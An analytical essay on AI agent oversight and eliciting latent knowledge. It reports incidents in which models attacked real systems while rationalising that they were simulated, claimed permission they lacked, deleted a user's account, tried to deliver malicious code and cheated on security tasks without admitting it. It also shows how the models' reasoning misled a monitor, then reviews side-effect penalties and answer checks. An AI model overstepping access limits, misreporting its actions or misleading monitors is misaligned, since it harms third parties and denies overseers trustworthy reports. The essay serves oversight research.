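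This seems to conflict with the UK results, where plain statements about a real victim didn't stop the same model. Timing may explain some of the difference. The unambiguous line appeared in the latest output, before the model had committed to its plan, whereas the UK researchers added their statements to a summary of an attack already under way. Anthropic measured a similar effect with a reminder of which systems were in scope. Near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since reading it. A fact or rule in an agent's records may therefore influence its next action much less than one it has just read.

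### A real company and no permission

Another incident more clearly involves an answer that the model could have derived. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the hidden data in its fictional target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. It copied and altered that company's user records. When researchers asked about the target at different points during the attack, the model correctly said 89% of the time that it was a real operating company. But it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system.

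The model had hardly considered whether it had permission. When researchers replayed the key moments, only 1.5% of the reruns included reasoning that questioned who owned the system or had authorised access. But when they asked the model who had granted permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time, without needing new information, that it had none.

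Anthropic then supplied the facts separately. When given a registration record showing that the company had been in business for years, the model acted against the real system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it only reading data, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The model's decision therefore depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the company was real. Before an agent acts, a manager could learn more by asking who gave it permission than by asking whether anyone real is involved.

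In one of these exchanges, the model went on to list actions it shouldn't have taken, including a request that had probably deleted a real user's account. It had made the request without working out how it would affect that user. Models often answer questions about their past actions badly from memory, but this one could presumably answer because the record of its actions was still in its context.

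### Predictions that depend on an unsettled fact

Overseers might also ask an agent in advance what it would do if its target turned out to be real. An internal research model, which Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its assigned target when the exercise shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and reached the open internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time testing whether this internet was real. It wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica, and then broke into an unrelated system.

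Researchers asked this model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those 225 it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by scaling back what it planned to do. The prediction may well have been accurate, because in a separate test the model backed off in every rerun when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that it was dealing with a real company. When it had to infer this from the company's name, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Overseers would have learned from the model's answers how it acts when it knows a target is real, but not that it was about to attack a real one.

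The bias also depended on the model having no good way to stop. When the researchers told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A wrong belief about the target was useful to an agent that had to keep going. The robot described earlier similarly gains by leaving the floor unmeasured, though it leaves the question open instead of forming a belief.

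### What the reasoning and internal activity reveal

If Mythos 5 represented the truth while writing that everything was simulated, its internal activity might show it. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in English. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Using another tool, Anthropic found that activity associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" was slightly more common where the model called its surroundings simulated. This activity appeared at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in a matched sample.

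Both results would make sense if the model had stored doubts it didn't express. However, the first tool can produce false details, as the activation oracles did, and the second compares activity with single words. Anthropic calls the evidence weak. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the descriptions also suggested that the model was rationalising. The model was arguing for carrying on in these answers, so a tool might produce such a description from the text alone.

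Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its replies when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. The difference isn't large, but the model had the same evidence in both cases, so missing information can't explain it. This suggests that the model sometimes left out a concern it could have reported.

Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but it can mislead a reader in the same way it misleads the agent. One of Anthropic's automated monitors reviews records of completed runs for dangerous conduct. Given the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the setting was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. An overseer who wants to know what an agent's actions did may have to examine the actions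 and their results before reading the agent's account of them.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for the same bias in what models said when asked whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so favoured continuing the task. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which is just as likely if the maintainer is a real programmer. If these mistakes came from a lack of information or ability, some of them should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made them more often than less capable Claude models did.

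### Which harms the incident reports miss

In all these cases, the victims were on the causal path to the agent's goal, as tampering is in the SmartVault. To break into a system, an agent has to model that system, and to persuade a maintainer to accept code, it has to predict how the maintainer will react. Unsurprisingly, the models could say a good deal about their victims when asked. The incidents provide little evidence about harms off that path, such as floor wear.

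The way investigators find incidents makes this imbalance worse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Anthropic's July account reported three incidents after a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. That review missed the fourth incident. A later search flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had a model review them. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about break-ins, but a search for internet access wouldn't find an agent that slowly filled a permitted database with errors.

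The settings were also unusual. The models had instructions to attack something, their usual security safeguards were off, and each run in the Anthropic incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work. To see whether the UK incident was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 varied simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in at most 8%. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas the newer Claude models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

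The newer models may therefore give more weight to harm, or they may have recognised the test. They suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, whose reasoning included this suspicion in only 2% of runs. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly noted in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. Anthropic found a related problem outside security work, in simulated programming and data tasks that a model couldn't complete without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none.

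Answers that agents give after an incident are the least reliable evidence of what they had worked out before it. Opus 4.7 admitted that it had no permission in reply to a question that invited that answer, so it may have worked this out on the spot or simply agreed with the questioner. Agents may also fail to admit what they did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught all five models it tested cheating on security tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked. To find out what an agent expects its actions to do, overseers need its predictions before it acts, in a form they can compare with the results. They also need to ask about effects beyond the target, since an agent may accurately predict how a system will respond to an attack without predicting what will happen to the people who depend on that system.

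## Attempts to make agents represent what overseers care about

Developers can try to give an agent a reason to predict effects that don't matter to its task, by penalising side effects or by training it on the questions overseers ask. They can also build a separate system that works out answers on request, or overseers can settle for answers to fewer questions.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

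The obvious penalty requires a list. A robot that loses points for floor wear still has no reason to protect the paint or the fire door, and no designer can think of everything. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that needs no list, which they call attainable utility preservation (AUP). It replaces the reward $R$ with

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

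The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which stand for other tasks the agent might have had. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary task $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best at that task, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects on all these tasks, compared with doing nothing. The denominator is the total of those prospects, so the fraction doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the agent gives to this change.

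Suppose a shortcut across a weak strip of floor earns the warehouse robot 1 point and a detour earns 0.9. There are two auxiliary tasks, hauling heavy pallets across the strip and stacking shelves elsewhere, and the robot could earn 10 on either if it did nothing now. One trip over the strip would damage it so badly that the pallet task would be worth only 6. The fraction is then

$$\frac{|6 - 10| + |10 - 10|}{10 + 10} = 0.2.$$

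With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the 2019 experiments, the shortcut is worth $1 - 0.67 \times 0.2 \approx 0.87$. If the detour affects neither task, the robot takes it.

To get this right, the robot has to predict what its weight does to the strip, which it could ignore when only parcels counted. So the penalty makes the robot learn some of what was missing. But the managers see only the 0.2, and they would see the same 0.2 if the robot had left crates in front of the shelves and cut the stacking task from 10 to 6. They would also see it if the robot had repaired the strip and raised the pallet task to 14, because AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that hides to avoid being switched off keeps its ability to do other tasks, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. Managers who can inspect each $Q_i$ separately learn that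 the value for the pallet task has fallen, but not whether the strip has cracked or something is standing on it.

The auxiliary tasks also have to depend on the floor's condition. If both had been about the robot's position, wear would not have affected them, just as it doesn't affect deliveries. In the 2019 experiments, each auxiliary reward assigned a random number to every state, so it depended on everything in the state's description. Five of these rewards were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Random rewards would not protect the floor in this way if the robot's description of the warehouse didn't include wear.

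Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent could bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase and then destroy it, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. AUP agents that planned with a perfect model behaved well in all five. A version without a model still disabled the off-switch, because the penalty compares the agent's prospects only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. The planners avoided this by simulating up to nine steps ahead. AUP can therefore discourage delayed damage only if the agent's model contains the process that causes it, and predicting months of wear would require a very long simulation.

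Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and the reward ignored green cells. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green patterns. Over four tasks, AUP reduced side effects to between 28% and roughly 75% of an ordinary agent's level. In the task with random cell growth, it earned 11% more reward with 39% of the side effects, but in a task with many more green cells it earned less reward than the ordinary agent. Training took 8 GPU-hours instead of 6.

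This agent had a single auxiliary reward, from a network that had learned to compress the screen into one number, and nobody chose what that number should represent. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked surprisingly poorly, although more had helped in the small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues thought that being able to interpret the learned values better would help explain why. So an agent can learn to spare most green cells while its developers don't fully understand what its penalty responds to.

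AUP has more trouble with slow damage than with a single bad trip. Suppose each trip over the strip lowers the pallet task by only 0.001, so that the same loss of 4 takes 4,000 trips. Over those trips, the penalties total about 0.15 and the shortcut earns an extra 400. The managers might accept that trade if asked. But the robot's values would give them little sign of the damage, because a 1% error in the estimate of $Q_i$ is 0.1, a hundred times the effect of one trip.

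### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason people mind side effects: they may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Their agent earns an extra reward in each state $s$,

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that. $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. Each future task is to reach one particular state, with all states equally likely to be the goal, and a task that has become impossible adds nothing.

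In the small model of the warehouse, with 10 positions and 10 levels of wear, a robot that wears the floor from level 3 to level 4 can never again reach the ten states at level 3, so it loses ten of a hundred possible tasks. It has to keep track of the wear to know this. But the next level of wear also removes ten tasks, whether it is a harmless scuff or the point at which the managers have to replace the floor. Wedging a cart where it blocks ten other states would cause much the same loss.

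Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible can lead it to interfere with people. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant, where the agent takes sushi away before a customer can eat it, because eating it would make all tasks that involve the sushi impossible. They fixed this by rewarding the agent only for tasks that would also have been possible if it had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing.

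Researchers disagree about when that default should start. AUP restarts it at each step, comparing acting with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues object that if an agent opens a door on its way out and the wind then threatens a vase, the broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. A robot that had to open the fire door would leave it open for the same reason. Their method starts the default at the beginning, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. However, in the 2019 study, starting there led some agents to rescue a vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break as it would have anyway.

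In four grid worlds, an agent without the extra reward caused 1, 1, 2 and 3 side effects per episode. Computing the future-task reward exactly reduced this to zero in the first three but ran out of memory in the fourth. A neural network that estimated the reward could handle all four, with averages of 0.12, 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects. The fourth was a version of Sokoban with only three boxes, so the exact calculation would be infeasible in a real building. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applied a similar idea to a block-moving robot by estimating the expected cost of later tasks. The robot put a block straight into a free area, whereas a short-sighted planner put it in a place it soon had to clear.

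Neither AUP nor the future-task reward protects everybody. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that they preserve the agent's own options. If the robot cuts the power to the cold store next door, the neighbour's food spoils, but the robot can deliver, stack and haul as well as before. The penalty is zero unless one of the robot's auxiliary tasks involves the cold store.

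Recent variants change the penalty without solving this problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the losses over several imagined value functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the value functions with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models that each judge one aspect of an action. People can then see from the record which overseer objected, which is more informative than the output of a random value function. But the overseers still have to notice the effect themselves, and the agent's world model may be as narrow as before.

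### Training on the questions themselves

If managers want to know about floor wear, the direct approach is to train the robot to predict it. Vakalis's models did come to represent a neglected parameter when it was added as a training target. The robot can also learn from predicting the measured wear whichever route it took, whereas it learns from a penalty only if its attempts receive different penalties. *RLVP* (2026) found an extreme case in software repair, where a model with 30 billion parameters passed none of the hidden tests in 156 attempts, so a reward for the share of tests passed would have been the same for every attempt.

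Someone has to supply the right answers, and measuring can take more resources than computing. Christiano and colleagues use 10,000 labelled examples as an illustration. If the robot needs that many and each measurement of the floor takes a minute, one question takes 167 hours of measuring. A thousand unrelated questions would take about 80 person-years. Christiano and colleagues also say that with 10,000 examples, the labels' error rate must be well below one in 10,000, because otherwise a reporter that copies the labellers' mistakes would score better than an honest one.

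A software agent's actions are easier to label, because a developer can declare what each tool does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four effects: it computes something, reads data, writes data that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because it can't be undone once the recipients have read it. The declaration takes a few lines per tool and also lists which records the tool reads and writes and whether repeating a call changes anything.

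The trained agents had to read data before changing it, avoid repeating writes that would create duplicates, and ask before taking irreversible actions. With examples of correct behaviour, a 4-billion-parameter model's task completion rate rose from 53% to 99%, and from 74% to 83% on an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The habit of asking first carried over only partly. A model that had never seen the declarations tied the habit to particular tool names and lost much of it when the names changed. Including the declarations in the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

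Even where labels take almost no effort to produce, an agent may learn how to handle the named cases without learning what they have in common. The declarations also cover only the tool's own records. "Writes to the delivery schedule" leaves out the driver who now misses the last train home, and the agent can complete every task in the simulated office without modeling the driver.

Overseers who rely on named questions must therefore think of the right ones before training. Covering 100 places, 10 kinds of damage and 10 dates already takes 10,000 questions. Nobody would label them all, so the agent has to generalise from the labelled questions to the rest. This is most plausible when the answers to both follow from the same facts. A robot that has learned to predict wear in eight aisles may well predict it in a ninth, but this gives little reason to expect it to represent the condition of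 the drains.

### Working out answers on request

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio presents a plan for Scientist AI, a system that would predict without having goals of its own. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that the SmartVault illustrates. The system would use the fact that questions in ordinary language can combine familiar ideas in ways nobody foresaw. The non-profit LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI.

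In Scientist AI, a variable is a statement, such as "the strip outside bay two has more than 5 mm of wear", and gets its meaning from its words rather than from examples, as it would in an ordinary Bayes net. A neural network estimates $P(Y \mid X, D)$, the probability that a statement $Y$ is true given a context $X$ and the training data $D$. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ strings of ten words. Even if only a tiny fraction of them make sense, there are too many statements to list in advance or for a network to store an answer for each.

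Much of what people write is false, so the training data must present a statement as true only if it is certain, such as a theorem with a proof. For any other statement, the data records only that someone wrote it. The network then has to explain why the person wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the statement is true. An overseer asks about the statement itself, in the form reserved for facts, to get the system's own estimate of whether it is true instead of what a person would probably say.

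For most questions, this design computes an answer when the question arrives instead of reading out one the system already has. The system may have computed nothing about bay two until a manager asks about it. The network learns a shortcut to the probability, so each answer takes little computation, but it can't skip steps that the answer needs. Bengio acknowledges that computing power limits what the system can deduce. A five-year forecast for the warehouse may take far more steps than the network can perform at once, and it also needs the trip records as context.

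The system can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Bengio argues that the system's confident answers become trustworthy as data and computing power grow, but that it may still fail to report things it could deduce. In the worst case it confirms only what people could have deduced themselves, so Bengio doesn't regard the plan as a full solution to ELK. For uncertain events, the overseer asks about the probability, such as whether the chance of a collapse is between 0.9 and 0.95. That claim is either true or false given the evidence, so the same argument applies.

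Bengio thinks this is enough for safety if people refuse to act whenever the system can't confirm that the risk of harm is low. Refusing also causes delays. If the robot makes 200 trips a day and the answer is "unknown" for 5% of them, ten parcels a day have to wait until someone looks at the floor. The guarantee also concerns a limit that no real system reaches, and in the talk Bengio supports it with arguments, not test results. Bengio can't rule out that a statement's meaning might drift inside the network, which would be hardest to notice for statements nobody ever checks.

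### Asking fewer questions

Overseers could also limit the questions they ask. In an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues argue that answers to a small class of questions may be enough to use powerful AI safely. They call getting these answers narrow elicitation. The questions must already make sense to people and have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts, so the AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

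The main concern is why things look fine. When a camera shows healthy people, the ordinary explanation is that healthy people are standing in front of it. But the camera might be pointing at a film, the people might be actors, or machines might be controlling their brains. Each alternative takes extra work to make the result look normal. The AI only has to report that the ordinary explanation is wrong, without describing that work in detail.

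Asking only why the observations look normal suits an agent with a limited model, because the answer is close to what the agent had to work out anyway. A film in front of the camera, like tampering in the SmartVault, is on the causal path to the observations. The appendix doesn't include this argument for such questions.

Getting from there to good long-term outcomes relies on delegation. A person can judge whether tomorrow's version of themselves has eaten, is unhurt and seems fit to make decisions. That later self can choose a later one, and so on, until someone wise enough decides the questions that are too hard today. Meanwhile, the AI keeps people safe and preserves their ability to choose. Christiano and colleagues assume that this is fairly easy, that people can safely wait, and that both the AI and the people reason sensibly.

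The daily comparison can miss slow harm. If a floor wears by 0.005 mm a day and fails at 5 mm, it lasts 1,000 days, but each day's judge sees a change of only 0.1% of the limit. Comparing the floor with its condition on the first day would reveal the trend, but only if someone thought to ask about floors. Christiano and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a slight change in the air impairs people's thinking too gradually for anyone to notice. They don't expect narrow questions to detect this, so they suggest keeping people in the conditions they are adapted to, which requires the AI to work out which changes might matter.

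Harm spread over many people is hard to see for a different reason. If a product gives each of 10 million users a one-in-a-million chance of dying each day, about ten die each day, or 3,650 a year. Each user who asks "Will I be safe tomorrow?" gets the correct answer, "almost certainly". How many users will die is also a narrow question with a definite answer, but someone has to ask it, and the AI has to have modelled the population.

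The proposal addresses irreversible harm by having the AI predict what the later delegates would think before it acts. If they would regret the loss of a forest or the only copy of an archive, the AI is supposed to take that regret into account when it decides. But predicting the regret takes additional work, and the AI has to notice that the archive exists. Preserving options in general, as AUP tries to do, would help with losses nobody has predicted, but it would have the same limits as AUP.

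Detecting manipulation also requires new computation. Christiano and colleagues imagine an advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, though no question about the process reveals a problem. They would compare this future with many others that looked equally good at the time, and be suspicious if the person loves paperclips in only one of them. They acknowledge that asking an AI for all these alternative futures may go beyond eliciting what it knows. Answering a short list of questions about tampering may therefore take little computation, but the extra checks that protect people from gradual change add back much of what the short list saves.

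### Checking an answer that nobody had before

An answer the agent has just computed could be honest but wrong, so overseers need a way to test it. For facts about the present, they can measure a sample. Suppose the robot estimates the wear on several thousand strips, and the managers measure 30 at random and find every estimate within 1 mm. If more than 10% of all the estimates were off by more than 1 mm, the chance of finding no such errors in the sample would be under 5%. To get the same assurance that the error rate is no more than 1%, the managers need about 300 measurements. At ten minutes each, the first check takes 5 hours and the second 50. The managers must choose the strips after the robot has submitted its estimates, because otherwise it could estimate only those strips carefully.

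Managers can't wait five years to test a five-year forecast. They can use the same model to predict next month's wear and compare the prediction with the floor's actual wear. This would expose a bad estimate of wear per trip, but it wouldn't reveal that the concrete starts to crumble in the fourth year.

Some answers come with material that makes them quicker to check than to find. If the robot shows its trip counts, its figure for wear per trip and the multiplication, a manager can redo the sum in seconds and use the time saved to test the inputs. Kovalenko and Redchych automate this kind of check with a program that replays an agent's recorded calls against the declared effects of the tools. The program needs no human labels or second model as a judge, but its results are only as good as the declarations. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) note that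 in realistic settings an action may affect people nobody has identified, and some effects show up only after it is done.

When overseers can't measure anything, they can test whether answers are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a pattern of computer activity makes tampering with the camera 49% likely and a truly safe diamond 1% likely. An honest reporter gives those two numbers. A reporter that imitates human judgement relies only on the 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. It assigns 25% to tampering and 25% to a safe diamond, and almost no probability to both at once. The unnaturally strong negative correlation between these two answers could reveal that it is imitating human judgement. However, a more capable reporter could look for such tests and adjust its answers to pass, and the tests require questioning the system about many situations.

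Overseers can also train several reporters in different ways and stop whenever any of them reports tampering. Christiano and colleagues would do this if they had to deploy a powerful AI at short notice. If ten reporters each raise false alarms independently on 1% of actions, people have to investigate almost 10% of actions. The method guards against a reporter that has learned to please its judges. It helps much less when the model lacks the answer, because ten reporters attached to a model with no data on the floor can all report that the floor is fine.

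The answer overseers most want to hear is also the hardest to verify. If the robot reports that it has damaged the strip outside bay two, a manager can walk over and look, but to check a report of no damage, the manager has to search the whole building and the cold store next door.
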